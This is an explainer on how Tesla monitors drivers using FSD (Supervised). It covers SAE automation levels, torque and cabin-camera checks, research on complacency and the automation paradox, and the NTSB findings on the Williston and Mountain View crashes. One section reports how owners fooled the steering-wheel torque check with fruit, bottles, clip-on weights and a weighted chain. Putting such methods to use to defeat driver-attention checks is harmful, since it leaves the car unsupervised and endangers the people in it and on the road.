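# How Tesla supervises the driver in Full Self-Driving (Supervised), from steering-wheel checks to the cabin camera

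## What the driver of a Level 2 car is asked to do

Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD (Supervised), is a driver-assistance package that Tesla offers by subscription. When it is on, the car steers, brakes and accelerates on most roads, including city streets. It also changes lanes, turns at junctions and parks at the end of the trip. A person has to sit in the driver's seat the whole time, watch the road and take over when the car does something wrong. Tesla called the software FSD Beta until spring 2024, and has called it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe since November 2026.

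Because the system depends on the driver, the car also uses driver monitoring, a set of sensors and rules for estimating whether the driver is attentive. In a Tesla, one sensor measures the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel, and a cabin camera above the rear-view mirror faces the driver. If the driver fails a check, the car gives an attention reminder (owners call it a "nag"), which is a visual or audible prompt to touch the wheel or look at the road. Since 2024 the camera has replaced the wheel sensor for most checks, and in the United States Tesla has made the reminders less frequent as the driving has improved. Whether fewer reminders are sensible depends largely on what the driver is there to do.

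### Who watches, and who acts

SAE International, a professional body of engineers, maintains the scale that the industry uses for driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (the car drives anywhere a person could). Levels 2, 3 and 4 differ mainly in who watches the road and who must act when the system makes a mistake.

In SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a Level 2 system continuously handles steering and speed, while the driver remains responsible for noticing anything that matters on the road and making sure the car responds to it. The system may detect a great deal by itself, but under this definition there are some events it cannot recognise or respond to. Nobody can list those events in advance, so the driver has to be ready to handle any of them.

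At Level 3, the system monitors the road under limited conditions, such as slow motorway traffic. The person may stop watching but must respond to a "request to intervene", and the system keeps driving for at least several seconds after issuing the request. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures. If a Level 4 car reaches the end of the motorway and the person in the driver's seat is asleep, the car stops safely by itself.

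The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), puts it more bluntly in *Levels of Automation*, which describes Level 2 as "You drive, you monitor" and Level 4 as "you ride". A handout from PAVE (2026), a public-education campaign on automated vehicles, adds that people using a Level 2 feature are driving even with their feet off the pedals and their hands off the steering wheel. *Driving Automation Definitions*, from Newly Possible, gives the rule of thumb that anyone expected to pay attention is still driving.

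FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system, however well it drives. A level describes how the manufacturer designed the driving to be divided between the driver and the system, and no outside test can measure that. SAE International also rejects fractional levels, so a very good Level 2 system is not a "Level 2.5". By the same logic, a driver who reads a book at the wheel still has the role of driver but is neglecting it.

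When Tesla began shipping version 15 to customers in November 2026, the driver still had to watch the road at all times (*Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US*, 2026), even though some of Tesla's own robotaxis carry passengers in Texas with no employee on board. The same requirement applies to the 93-year-old in a Tesla advertisement from that month. *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) points out that the drivers who most need such help may be the least able to supervise it.

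### The steps of a takeover

SAE International uses the word "supervise" for the Level 2 driver's job, which is to monitor what the system does, respond when it does something inappropriate, and do whatever driving remains. The standard distinguishes monitoring from noticing an alarm, since a person can hear a fire alarm go off without having been monitoring it. Being able to notice an alarm is enough at Level 3, but a Level 2 driver has to watch for problems without waiting for one.

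A takeover is the driver's resumption of control, whether or not the car asked for it. Railroad crossings make a good example. Baio (2025), in *Tesla self-driving function fails at some railroad crossings, drivers warn*, reported that dozens of owners described near-misses in which their cars failed to detect flashing lights, crossing signs or lowering arms. These are owners' accounts and give no rate of failure, but they show what kind of error the driver is there to catch. Suppose a car approaches such a crossing at 45 mph. The driver has to get through five steps:

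1. Look. The driver's eyes must be on the crossing, or return to it in time.
2. Notice the error. The lights are flashing *and the car is not slowing down*. Seeing the lights is only half of this.
3. Decide. Perhaps the car is about to brake, only later than the driver would. The driver can wait another second to find out, or step in now.
4. Get hands on the wheel and a foot to the brake.
5. Correct the error, by braking hard enough and steering if need be, without creating a new problem for the car behind.

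At 45 mph the car covers about 20 metres in every second that this takes.

Someone driving by hand goes through most of the same steps but can largely skip the second, because people generally know whether they are about to brake. A supervisor has to work it out from the car's behaviour, with little help from Tesla. In the *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* chapter of its US owner's manual, Tesla warns drivers never to predict where the system will stop or continue at an intersection, since its behaviour may appear inconsistent. The car's display of its surroundings doesn't settle the matter either, because the software may be using camera data that the display leaves out. The car may have detected a pedestrian who is missing from the screen. Version 15 replaces this display with a generated video in which arrows mark the system's planned turns. That might make some errors easier to catch early,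 though the driver has to look away from the road to see the arrows.

Hands-free use, in which drivers may take their hands off the wheel but must watch the road, lengthens the fourth step. In principle it doesn't change the other four, but whether that holds in practice depends on how drivers behave.

The car may give no warning before any of this. If the system detects that it cannot steer, a chime sounds and a message tells the driver to take over immediately. The car also alerts the driver if the feature shuts off, for example because something has covered a camera. These alarms cover only failures that the software has detected, so a crossing it has not recognised triggers no alarm. The US edition of Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* cautions that the car can suddenly swerve even when conditions look normal and straightforward.

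Tesla has told drivers much the same from early on. Car Throttle's *Tesla Says Its 'Full Self Driving' Beta "May Do The Wrong Thing"* reports that FSD Beta testers saw an on-screen warning that the software "may do the wrong thing at the worst time". The phrase was still in the pop-up that new users had to click through during the 2024 free trial, according to InsideEVs' *PSA To New Full Self-Driving Testers*.

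### What a car can measure

A car can measure where a driver's hands are, roughly where the head is pointing, and often where the eyes are looking, but not whether the driver understands what is happening on the road.

The older method is the torque check, which tests attention by measuring the turning force of the driver's hands on the steering wheel. A slight tug is enough. The cabin camera monitors whether the driver keeps looking away from the road, where the hands and arms are, and whether a phone or other handheld device is in view. Tesla says the camera works without a full view of the eyes, for instance through sunglasses, so it presumably relies partly on head position. When the camera has no clear view of the hands and arms, the car again prompts the driver to tug the wheel.

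Eyes on the road are evidence that the first step of a takeover is under way, and hands on the wheel are evidence that the fourth will be quick. Nothing in the car measures what happens between them, when the driver notices an error and decides what to do about it. A camera trained on the driver's face may record the same thing whether the driver is looking at the flashing lights while thinking about dinner or while already moving a foot towards the brake. An attentive driver can also appear inattentive because they have looked away from the road ahead to check a side street for cyclists.

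In the Netherlands edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations*, Tesla tells drivers that the monitoring may issue alerts when they are attentive and may stay silent when they are not. It adds that the absence of a warning does not make it acceptable to stop paying attention. A driver who treats silence as permission is relying on a sensor that cannot detect most of what attention involves.

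SAE International notes that ordinary drivers glance away from the road to tune a radio or adjust the cabin temperature, and that monitoring the road therefore need not mean watching it continuously. SAE allows "short periods" of looking away but doesn't specify how many seconds, so anyone who programs a camera to issue reminders has to choose a number.

The closest thing to a measure of the driver's understanding is what the driver does when the car makes a mistake, but by then it is too late for a prompt. Since version 14.3.3, Tesla has invited drivers to select a reason on the main screen after they take over, according to the release notes in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.7* (2026). The answers presumably help Tesla find faults in the car's driving, but they come only from drivers who stepped in, so they leave out the errors that drivers missed.

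### Distraction, drowsiness and complacency

People fail at supervision in different ways, and a reminder does not help equally with all of them.

A distracted driver is awake and able to drive but is paying attention to something else, such as a phone, the centre screen or a child in the back seat. Drivers often look at whatever is distracting them, and a camera can detect that. A prompt is a reasonable remedy because looking up restores most of the driver's awareness of the road, though it takes a moment longer to work out what the traffic has been doing. Distraction is much harder to detect when the driver's eyes stay on the road, as they may during a heated phone call.

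Drowsiness weakens the driver's ability to supervise the car. A drowsy driver may face forwards with both hands on the wheel and still be slow at every step, or asleep. The eyelids are a better sign of drowsiness than the direction of the head, and Toyota was already selling a car in 2008 that monitored them. A chime may rouse a drowsy driver for a while, but it does not make them less tired.

Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than its chance of failure warrants. A complacent driver can be wide awake, look at the road and hold the wheel but have stopped checking whether the car is about to make a mistake, so posture doesn't reveal the problem. SAE International lists over-reliance due to complacency among the problems that monitoring the user is meant to counter, and considers such monitoring useful mainly at Levels 2 and 3. However, the sensors detect complacency only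 once it leads to visible behavior, such as holding a phone.

The definition also includes the chance of failure, which the driver doesn't know. Tesla claims that version 15 improved the "critical intervention rate" by a factor of 25, but *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* notes that the company has not said what counts as a critical intervention or what the baseline is. Tesla does publish a crash figure of about 6 million miles per major collision with the system engaged in North America, which no independent party has audited. At 12,000 miles a year, that would be one such collision in 500 years of driving. The figure covers the software and its supervisor together, so drivers can't use it to work out how often the software would have crashed without them.

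Phil Duan, a self-driving lead at Tesla, wrote that the gain from version 14 to version 15 is hard to notice on any single drive and shows up only over millions of miles. If so, owners cannot learn the right amount of vigilance from their own driving either, and a long run of good trips will tend to make them less vigilant than they should be. This is the automation paradox, in which people supervise a system less well as it becomes more reliable. The release notes for version 14.3.3 announce a display of the driver's longest streak without an intervention, and further down they include the warning "Do not become complacent."

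### The software versions

Tesla changes its driver monitoring through software updates, so the rules in the same car can differ from one season to the next.

| Version | First release to customers | Driver monitoring |
|---|---|---|
| FSD Beta | October 2020 | Mainly torque checks; testers must keep their hands on the wheel |
| 12.3 | March 2024 | Still mainly torque checks; "Supervised" replaces "Beta" in the name that spring |
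| 12.4 | Mid-2024 | The cabin camera replaces most torque checks |
| 13 | Late 2024 | The camera check stays, with fewer reminders in the United States |
| 14 | October 2025 | The camera check stays, and US reminders go on thinning out |
| 14.3.3 | Late May 2026 | Better tracking of the eyes, by Tesla's account |
| 15 | November 2026 (first cars) | The camera check works more often with hats and sunglasses |

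Tesla's accounts of when 14.3.3 gained better eye tracking differ. In the first build, which Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026) records, Tesla still listed it as an upcoming improvement. The build of 3 June listed it as done. Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v14.3.3 driver monitoring* (2026) reports that Tesla said it had been active since the first rollout in late May.

Strictness can also vary within a version. Drivers choose a speed profile, which sets how fast the car goes and how readily it changes lanes. In Teslarati's informal test of version 14.3.3, the reminders came sooner in the faster profiles. In the release notes for version 15, which appear in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla announced that it was reducing strictness in those profiles.

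Old and new versions are also in use at the same time. On 17 November 2026, four days before announcing version 15, Tesla began sending out an update that contained version 14.3.13, as Tesla Mag's *« Pas suffisamment attentif »* (2026) reported. Cars with Tesla's older computer got a reduced "Lite" edition of 14.3 in the same update.

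## What research before 2020 found about people who watch reliable machines

Psychologists described the automation paradox in factories and cockpits decades before it affected drivers. Much of their evidence comes from students working at a screen, and researchers still disagree about how far it applies to trained operators, let alone ordinary drivers. Two studies are more directly relevant to cars, one conducted on a Volvo test track and the other using cameras in Tesla drivers' cars. Their findings seem at first to contradict each other.

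### The operator of an automatic plant

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), the classic paper on the subject, contains no experiment. It mainly discusses process plants, where a computer runs things under normal conditions and a person sits in the control room in case something goes wrong. Bainbridge argued that designers automate whatever they can work out how to automate and leave the remaining tasks to the operator, regardless of whether people are good at them.

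One of the operator's tasks is to notice when something is wrong. Bainbridge drew on laboratory studies of vigilance going back to 1950, in which even highly motivated people could not keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happened. She concluded that watching for rare faults is humanly impossible and that an alarm has to do it. But an operator who has seen the automatic system run acceptably for a long time won't watch it closely enough to notice if the alarm stops working. The classic remedy was to make the operator keep a log of the readings, but Bainbridge pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A driver may similarly tug the wheel at each prompt without paying attention to the road.

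The operator also has to take over, which gets harder without practice. Someone who used to run the process smoothly by hand may now overcorrect and set it swinging. Operators also need time to build a mental picture of what the plant is doing. Bainbridge noted that people who ran plants manually might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before they took control. Someone who has only been monitoring, and must act at once, has very little information to go on. Something is also wrong with the plant at that point, so the job probably takes more skill than usual. She came to the odd conclusion that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the most investment in training that person.

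Bainbridge's advice depended on how quickly a process can fail. If it can wait several minutes, the operator has time to work out what is happening. If it can fail within a few seconds and without warning, she wanted a reliable automatic response at whatever cost. If engineers couldn't provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they shouldn't build the plant. A car that fails to brake for a railroad crossing at 45 mph leaves its driver a few seconds to respond. Bainbridge did allow that well-practiced responses can buy time in somewhat slower emergencies, and braking is very well practiced among adult drivers.

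Parts of this apply poorly to cars. More happens on a street than on a plant operator's display, although errors by the car may be as rare as faults in a plant. Most people who use FSD (Supervised) today also learned to drive by hand and can still do it. The same was true of Bainbridge's first generation of monitors, who had been manual operators, but she worried that they were relying on skills that later generations would never acquire.

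### Complacency in the laboratory

Ten years later, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported what they considered the first empirical evidence that complacency makes people perform worse. Participants did several tasks at once, one of which was automated. The automation's reliability stayed constant in one condition and varied in the other. After about 20 minutes, people in the constant condition were substantially worse at detecting the automation's failures than people in the variable condition.

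The researchers compared steady reliability with changing reliability, not good machines with bad ones. Even a mediocre machine can be steady. Consistency seems to have made people less watchful, presumably because it gave them no reason to revise their opinion of the machine. A car that rarely makes mistakes looks consistent to its driver, so the result bears on the automation paradox, but less directly than a test of high against low reliability would.

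In the same experiment, people whose only task was monitoring detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the reliability was constant. This suggests that a driver who only watches the road might do quite well, and that a camera that stops people from using their phones would help by removing the competing task. But a laboratory session has to contain enough failures to measure detection, and no session can last long enough to include an error that occurs once in several thousand miles.

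When Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency in 2010, the usual explanation was that people monitor a machine less because it has worked properly for a long time. This makes the first failure the dangerous one. Monitoring less can be reasonable, since someone with three jobs to do should check the most reliable one least often. But it is hard to know how much less to monitor, because a long run without failures is consistent with a range of failure rates.

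In *From Here to Autonomy* (2017), a review of several decades of research, Mica Endsley called the broader pattern the "automation conundrum". The more autonomous and reliable a system becomes, the less situation awareness its operators have (roughly, their grasp of what is going on and what is about to happen), and the less likely they are to be able to take over when needed. The conundrum does not specify how quickly these losses grow as systems improve, so it leaves open whether they are large enough to cancel the gains.

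### The lumberjack effect and its critics

The best-known attempt to measure the losses is a 2014 meta-analysis by Linda Onnasch and three colleagues. They pooled 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. A machine can gather information, interpret it, choose an action or carry it out, and the degree of automation rises as the machine does more of these things or does them more completely. The team expected more automation to improve results while it worked and make them worse when it stopped working. This is called the "lumberjack effect", after the idea that taller trees have farther to fall.

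Because the experiments measured different things, the researchers converted the results to ranks and calculated rank correlations, which run from −1 to +1. Across 16 experiments, people with more automation tended to perform better in normal operation (a correlation of +0.51). They tended to perform worse when the automation had broken down and they had to do the job by hand (−0.34, across nine experiments). Situation awareness also tended to be lower with more automation (−0.29), though the individual studies disagreed a good deal.

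The trade-off was sharpest in experiments where automation moved from interpreting information to choosing the action. In those experiments, the correlation between the degree of automation and performance after a breakdown was −0.90, although that figure seems to come from only two experiments. FSD (Supervised) goes well beyond that level of automation, because it chooses and carries out almost every action.

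The degree of automation differs from reliability, however. Version 15 of Tesla's software does about the same share of the driving as version 14 but, according to Tesla, does it better. The meta-analysis is therefore more useful for understanding the change from driving by hand to supervising than the change from one version to the next.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, objected that these results don't support predictions about complex professional work. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants other than students, and in one of those four, military personnel did a task unrelated to their expertise. Jamieson and Skraaning compared the four and found little sign of a pattern. Airline pilots did better with more automation in routine operation. More automation made no difference for air traffic controllers on any measure,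 and theirs was the only one of the four experiments that measured what happened after a breakdown. Jamieson and Skraaning also presented their own data from licensed nuclear operators in a full-scale simulator, where more automation left routine performance unchanged and improved situation awareness.

Jamieson and Skraaning later tested the lumberjack prediction directly, with expert operators on realistic tasks, and found no support for it. They published the results in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. As their title suggests, they agreed that the experiment had found no effect of the degree of automation (DOA) but argued that it had not properly tested the trade-off.

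Someone supervising a Tesla may have decades of practice at driving but almost none at supervising, and needs no separate licence to supervise. Such a driver seems closer to the students than to the nuclear operators, but this is a guess, and finding out would require testing drivers.

### Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel

Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018), in *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, tested 106 Volvo Cars employees who did not work on driving automation. Each sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that followed another car around a rural test track at up to 70 km/h. For 30 minutes, special software steered, held the speed and kept the distance almost faultlessly. Then the car in front swerved around a balloon mock-up of a stationary car or a filled garbage bag in the lane, leaving the participant about three seconds to react. The obstacle had also been briefly visible in a bend,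 14 seconds before the car reached it.

The researchers ran three experiments, adding more instruction and more reminders as they went.

| Drivers | Instruction beforehand | Reminders | Result at the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | A few sentences | None | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered away |
| 16 | A two-page manual | Eyes | 5 crashed (31%) |
| 30 | Half an hour of training | Eyes | 7 crashed (23%) |
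| 30 | Half an hour of training | Eyes and hands | 9 crashed (30%) |

The first group received no reminders. More than a third of these drivers looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once. The longest glance lasted almost 40 seconds, with the driver gazing at the centre of the steering wheel. One participant was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Only one of the 30 had begun to steer before the car braked. Those who had felt no urge to act most often explained that they trusted the car.

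In the second experiment, drivers got a message if they looked away from the road for longer than 3.4 seconds, or for most of the past 12 seconds. A person in the back seat watched their faces on video and triggered the messages, standing in for a driver-monitoring camera. With the messages, no driver looked away for more than eight seconds, as some in the first group had, and the typical share of off-road glances that lasted over two seconds fell from 11.3% to 7.0%. Drivers looked away more often than the first group had, but for less time.

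This time the car did not brake for the obstacle, and five of the 16 drivers hit it. All five had their eyes on the road ahead throughout the last five seconds.

In the third experiment, the researchers gave 60 new participants more explicit training, with videos stating that the car would not detect objects on the road and that the driver would have to brake or steer. Half the drivers also got a reminder if they took their hands off the wheel for more than five seconds, with a sound added after ten. Sixteen of the 60 still crashed. Nine of them were in the group that got reminders and seven were in the other group, a difference far too small to be meaningful. Seven of the nine had their hands on the wheel just before the collision.

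Most of these people were waiting for the car to act, and 11 of the 16 said they had realised too late that they needed to act themselves. One driver recalled thinking that the car would brake or stop, and being about to brake just as it became too late. Across the second and third experiments, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car at an average of 6.2 out of 7, compared with 3.8 for those who didn't. Some cited how well it had driven until then. The car's half hour of good driving seems to have influenced them more than the half-hour briefing on its limits, which some participants had received up to two weeks earlier.

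An earlier mistake by the car didn't prevent this. Halfway through the second experiment, the car drifted into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers let it. They encountered the garbage bag 15 minutes later. Either the drivers had learned nothing from the drift about how the car handles obstacles, or they had regained their trust in it by then.

Most of the 21 drivers who crashed were looking, and seven had their hands on the wheel. Of the five steps of a takeover, they failed at recognising that the car was not going to act and deciding to act themselves. A camera that tracked only their eyes would have classified most of them as attentive. A torque check would probably have flagged the 14 whose hands were off the wheel, but the group that got reminders to keep their hands on the wheel crashed no less often than the others.

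Where drivers looked was somewhat related to whether they crashed. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had glanced away in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of those who avoided the obstacle. That is about nine drivers who looked away, six of whom crashed, and 51 who did not, ten of whom crashed. So a monitor that detects glances away from the road does identify drivers at greater risk. But if every driver had kept their eyes on the road as those 51 did, about one in five might still have hit the obstacle.

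Victor and colleagues acknowledged that results on public roads might be different. The participants knew they were in a study, test leaders rode along, and there was no other traffic. Some who hit the garbage bag said that a controlled test probably wasn't dangerous, and two had decided not to intervene. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other people would. No group drove by hand, so nobody knows how many ordinary drivers would have hit an obstacle that appeared three seconds ahead. A later simulator study, *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, included manual driving, and its participants made their first relevant manoeuvre significantly later when the car was driving.

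### Autopilot drivers who took over in time

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT, reported a much more reassuring result from everyday driving. Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler driver-assistance system, keeps the car in its lane and at a distance from the car ahead. Drivers in the study used it for 34.8% of their miles. The team examined 18,928 occasions on which Autopilot was switched off or overridden. Several people had to agree on whether each occasion involved a "tricky situation", and they concluded that 8,729 did.

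Rei, in *MIT Study*, a summary on the technology site Slashdot, gives the total distance as 323,384 miles and breaks down the drivers' responses. In 90.6% of the tricky situations the driver acted before the problem developed, and in 4.5% the driver reacted promptly once it had. The remaining 4.9% fell under "other". None involved a slow response or a missed hazard. (Rei counts 8,682 tricky situations, so the two totals differ slightly.)

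Fridman and colleagues called their finding "functional vigilance". According to The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users Comes With Massive Caveats*, the term covers a driver's ability both to detect critical signals and to judge when and where to hand over to the automation. Someone who switches Autopilot off before a confusing set of roadworks therefore counts as vigilant. That seems fair, because knowing where the machine is weak is a large part of supervising it. The Volvo participants had only half an hour to learn where their system was weak.

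The sample has a serious gap, though, because the researchers started from the moments when Autopilot disengaged. If a driver missed a hazard but the car handled it, or another motorist got out of the way, Autopilot stayed on and the researchers did not count the event. Zero misses in about 8,700 hazards would put the true share below roughly one in 2,900, with 95% confidence, if the sample were representative, but it leaves out many of the cases in which drivers would have missed something. The cameras pointed at the drivers may also have made them more careful than usual, and the researchers limited their claim to the drivers in the dataset.

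These drivers also got frequent practice at handling tricky situations. They covered about 112,500 miles on Autopilot and met such a situation at least once every 13 miles or so, which is about every quarter of an hour at motorway speed. Few people will forget that a machine needs watching when they run into problems that often.

The difference in the systems' reliability largely explains why the two studies reached different results. The MIT drivers supervised a system that regularly needed help, and they learned where it needed it, whereas the Volvo drivers supervised one that had been nearly perfect until it suddenly failed. Neither study followed people through months of driving with very few errors, the situation most relevant to recent versions of FSD (Supervised). Later research has also been inconsistent, and *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior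 and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) described the findings on partly automated driving as mixed.

### When better software makes a car less safe

Some simple arithmetic shows what is at stake. Suppose that the car makes errors at a certain rate and that the driver misses a certain share of them. Then:

*unhandled errors per mile = errors per mile × share the driver misses*

If a car makes one error every 100 miles and its driver misses 1% of them, one error goes unhandled every 10,000 miles. If the software improves tenfold, to one error every 1,000 miles, but the driver relaxes and misses 10%, the rate is still one every 10,000 miles, so the improvement has not made driving safer. If the driver misses 20%, one error goes unhandled every 5,000 miles, and the improved car is twice as dangerous as the original.

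These figures are invented, and the automation paradox doesn't imply that real cars behave this way. The paradox concerns only the share of errors that drivers miss. A better car is more dangerous only if that share grows by a larger factor than the error rate shrinks.

The effect of inattention is also limited, because drivers can't miss more than 100% of the software's errors. If they miss 5% to begin with, inattention can increase unhandled errors at most 20-fold. A 25-fold improvement in the software, which is what Tesla claims for version 15 in critical interventions, would then leave fewer unhandled errors even if every driver fell asleep. If drivers miss only 1% to begin with, the same improvement is cancelled once they miss 25%. The risk that better software leads to more unhandled errors is therefore greater when drivers start out very vigilant, as the MIT drivers apparently did.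 This limit is also the best argument for eventually relaxing supervision, because if the software keeps improving, the driver's behavior will at some point no longer matter much. The danger is in the period before then, and the formula can't be used to predict how long that period will last.

The Volvo results suggest how much attention reminders might reduce the share of errors that drivers miss. If drivers miss every error while looking elsewhere and 20% of errors while watching the road, as in the third experiment, then drivers who look elsewhere 20% of the time miss 36% of errors overall. Reminders that cut this time to 5% would lower the misses to 24%, a worthwhile reduction of a third. Reminders to watch the road could not bring the figure below 20%, because drivers would still miss that share while watching. The true numbers on the road are surely different, and probably much lower.

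People outside Tesla can't put real values into the formula because they don't have a baseline error rate or a count of the errors that drivers miss.

The formula also gives all errors equal weight, so a clumsy lane change counts as much as running a red light. If engineers fix the common, mild errors first, the remaining ones may be worse on average, and a falling error rate will then overstate the gain in safety. A fuller version would weight each type of error by the harm it does and by how often drivers miss it. The same conditions can cause an error and make the driver miss it, as when low sun hides a crossing signal from both the cameras and the driver. Classing errors as either caught or missed is also crude, because a driver who brakes half a second late may still turn a fatal crash into a minor one.

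People may also use a better system on more of their trips, and the added distance would give them more errors in total to catch. The formula does not compare either car with one driven by hand, and human drivers make mistakes too.

Finally, supervisors also cause problems. A nervous driver may brake unnecessarily and get hit from behind, or grab the wheel during a manoeuvre the car was handling correctly. A driver who has learned to trust the car will probably do this less, so relaxing has a real benefit. On-screen reminders can add to the problem because the driver has to look away from the road to read them.

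## Steering-wheel checks and the 2023 recall, 2015 to April 2024

Tesla released Autosteer, the steering half of Autopilot, in October 2015. For more than five years, the car checked the driver's attention only by measuring force on the steering wheel. Tesla added a camera check in May 2021 but kept the wheel check as the main test until 2024. In the Volvo experiment, drivers who got reminders to hold the wheel crashed about as often as those who didn't, so the wheel check could be expected to miss much inattention. US investigators reached the same conclusion from the logs of Teslas that had crashed.

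### What the steering wheel can detect

The steering-wheel check uses a sensor that cars with electric power steering already have. A bar in the steering column twists slightly when the driver turns the wheel against the resistance of the tyres, and the car uses the amount of twist to set how hard the steering motor helps. When Autosteer is on, the motor turns the column. If nobody is holding the wheel, the wheel turns freely with the column and the bar barely twists. A hand on the rim adds weight and drag, which twist the bar, and if the twist passes a threshold, the software counts this as a hand on the wheel.

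Torque is force multiplied by distance from the centre of the wheel, and the sensor measures only the total. If a driver's right hand rests on the right side of the rim, 18 cm from the centre, and presses down with the weight of 200 grams, it produces about 0.35 newton metres of clockwise torque. A left hand resting the same way on the opposite side produces an equal anticlockwise torque, so the total is zero. A driver who is properly holding the wheel with both hands on a straight road can therefore get a reminder to hold it. One still hand can also go undetected if it rests at the very top or bottom of the rim.

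A 200-gram weight hung on the right side of the rim gives the same reading as the right hand alone, for as long as it hangs there. Owners worked this out early, and some jammed an orange or a water bottle into the wheel. One company sold a clip-on weight called Autopilot Buddy until NHTSA told it to stop in 2018. In 2021, engineers at Consumer Reports hung a weighted chain on the wheel of a Model Y, and the car drove around their test track with nobody in the driver's seat. AgriNews (2023) reported in an explainer on the recall that some drivers found the check easy to fool.

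Pulling too hard on the wheel overrides Autosteer and switches it off. Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, the half of Autopilot that manages speed, may stay on, so the car could keep going at 65 mph with nobody steering. To answer a reminder, the driver has to pull hard enough for the sensor to register it without switching Autosteer off.

If the sensor registered no torque for long enough, a message on the display told the driver to hold the wheel. The display then flashed, a chime sounded, and a louder one followed if the driver did nothing. After that, the car slowed down with its hazard lights on. Early versions could wait several minutes before the first message. In September 2016, Tesla added a lockout: a driver who ignored three audible warnings within an hour lost Autosteer until they parked. Tesla also shortened the waits in later updates. But a driver who tugged the wheel at every prompt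 could still look at a phone in between without triggering the louder warnings or the lockout.

### Williston and Mountain View

On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown's Model S drove under a tractor-trailer crossing the highway near Williston, Florida, killing him. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and can recommend changes but not order them, found that Autopilot had been on for 37 of the trip's 41 minutes. In that time, the sensor registered hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The car prompted Brown seven times, and he evidently put a hand back for a few seconds each time, which was all the car required.

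NHTSA found that the driver should have been able to see the truck for at least seven seconds. It closed its own inquiry in January 2017 without seeking a recall, but AgriNews noted that the agency criticised how Tesla marketed Autopilot.

The NTSB went further that September. It blamed the truck driver for failing to yield and Brown for inattention due to overreliance on the automation. It also found that Tesla's design had allowed Brown to disengage from driving for long periods. It called steering torque "a poor surrogate means" of measuring engagement, because driving is a visual task and a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road. The board recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict such systems to the conditions they were designed for, and find better ways to sense whether drivers are engaged and alert those who are not.

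Walter Huang's Model X crashed in Mountain View, California, on 23 March 2018. Autopilot steered it out of its lane and into the space where an exit lane splits off from the highway, and it hit the barrier at about 71 mph, killing Huang. He had probably been playing a game on his phone. Autopilot had last reminded him to hold the wheel more than 15 minutes earlier. The steering-wheel torque sensor registered his hands for 34 seconds of the final minute but not in the last six seconds, so until then the check had detected little sign that he wasn't supervising.

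In its 2020 report on the Mountain View crash, the NTSB named Tesla's "ineffective monitoring of driver engagement" as a contributing cause. It noted that Tesla was the only one of six carmakers that had not responded to its 2017 recommendations. The NTSB repeated those recommendations and asked NHTSA to work with SAE International on performance standards for driver monitoring. It also asked NHTSA to then require every new Level 2 car to have monitoring that met those standards.

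In May 2018 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Tesla's engineers had wanted to monitor drivers with eye tracking and that executives had rejected it, partly over cost. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, replied on Twitter that the company had rejected eye tracking because it was ineffective, not because of its cost. In an April 2019 interview with Lex Fridman, he argued that monitoring makes sense while a system is no more reliable than a human driver but doesn't help much once the system is dramatically better.

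That agrees with the arithmetic of unhandled errors, but Musk's prediction was far too early. He expected that by 2020 at the latest, human intervention would make the car less safe, but Tesla still requires supervision in late 2026.

### The camera, the Safety Score and a promise of fewer reminders

The Model 3 had carried a cabin camera since 2017, but Tesla did not use it to check attention at first. In March 2021 Musk said that Tesla had removed some FSD Beta testers who did not watch the road closely enough. According to its release notes, a software update that May let the car use the camera to detect and alert inattentive drivers while Autopilot was on. Tesla kept the torque check as well. Older Model S and Model X cars had no cabin camera, so nothing changed for their drivers.

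In September 2021 Tesla began offering FSD Beta to more owners, whom it chose using a Safety Score. The score ran from 0 to 100 and combined five factors: forward-collision warnings, hard braking, aggressive turning, following too closely, and forced Autopilot disengagements. In a forced disengagement, the car switched Autopilot off for the rest of the trip after the driver ignored repeated warnings. Tesla first invited owners who scored 100.

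Four of the five factors measure how smoothly and cautiously someone drives by hand, and only the fifth, forced disengagements, relates to supervising the system. Measuring manual driving is a sensible way to find careful people, but as Bainbridge argued about plant operators, running a process and watching a machine run it are different jobs. Tesla lowered the required score in steps, and in November 2022 it opened FSD Beta to any owner in North America who had paid for it.

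Tesla kept the strike system, in which each forced disengagement counted as one strike. A tester with five strikes, or three in a car without a cabin camera, lost access to FSD Beta. Testers could get strikes for inattention, but also for holding the wheel too lightly for the sensor to detect.

On 31 December 2022, the owner of a popular pro-Tesla account suggested on Twitter that anyone with more than 10,000 miles on FSD Beta should be able to turn off the steering-wheel reminder. Musk replied, "Agreed, update coming in Jan." Within days, NHTSA confirmed that it had contacted Tesla about the exchange. In July 2023, NHTSA ordered Tesla to hand over information about "Elon mode", the press's name for a software configuration that let drivers go for long periods without a prompt to touch the wheel. The agency wrote that relaxing the controls could lead to more inattention.

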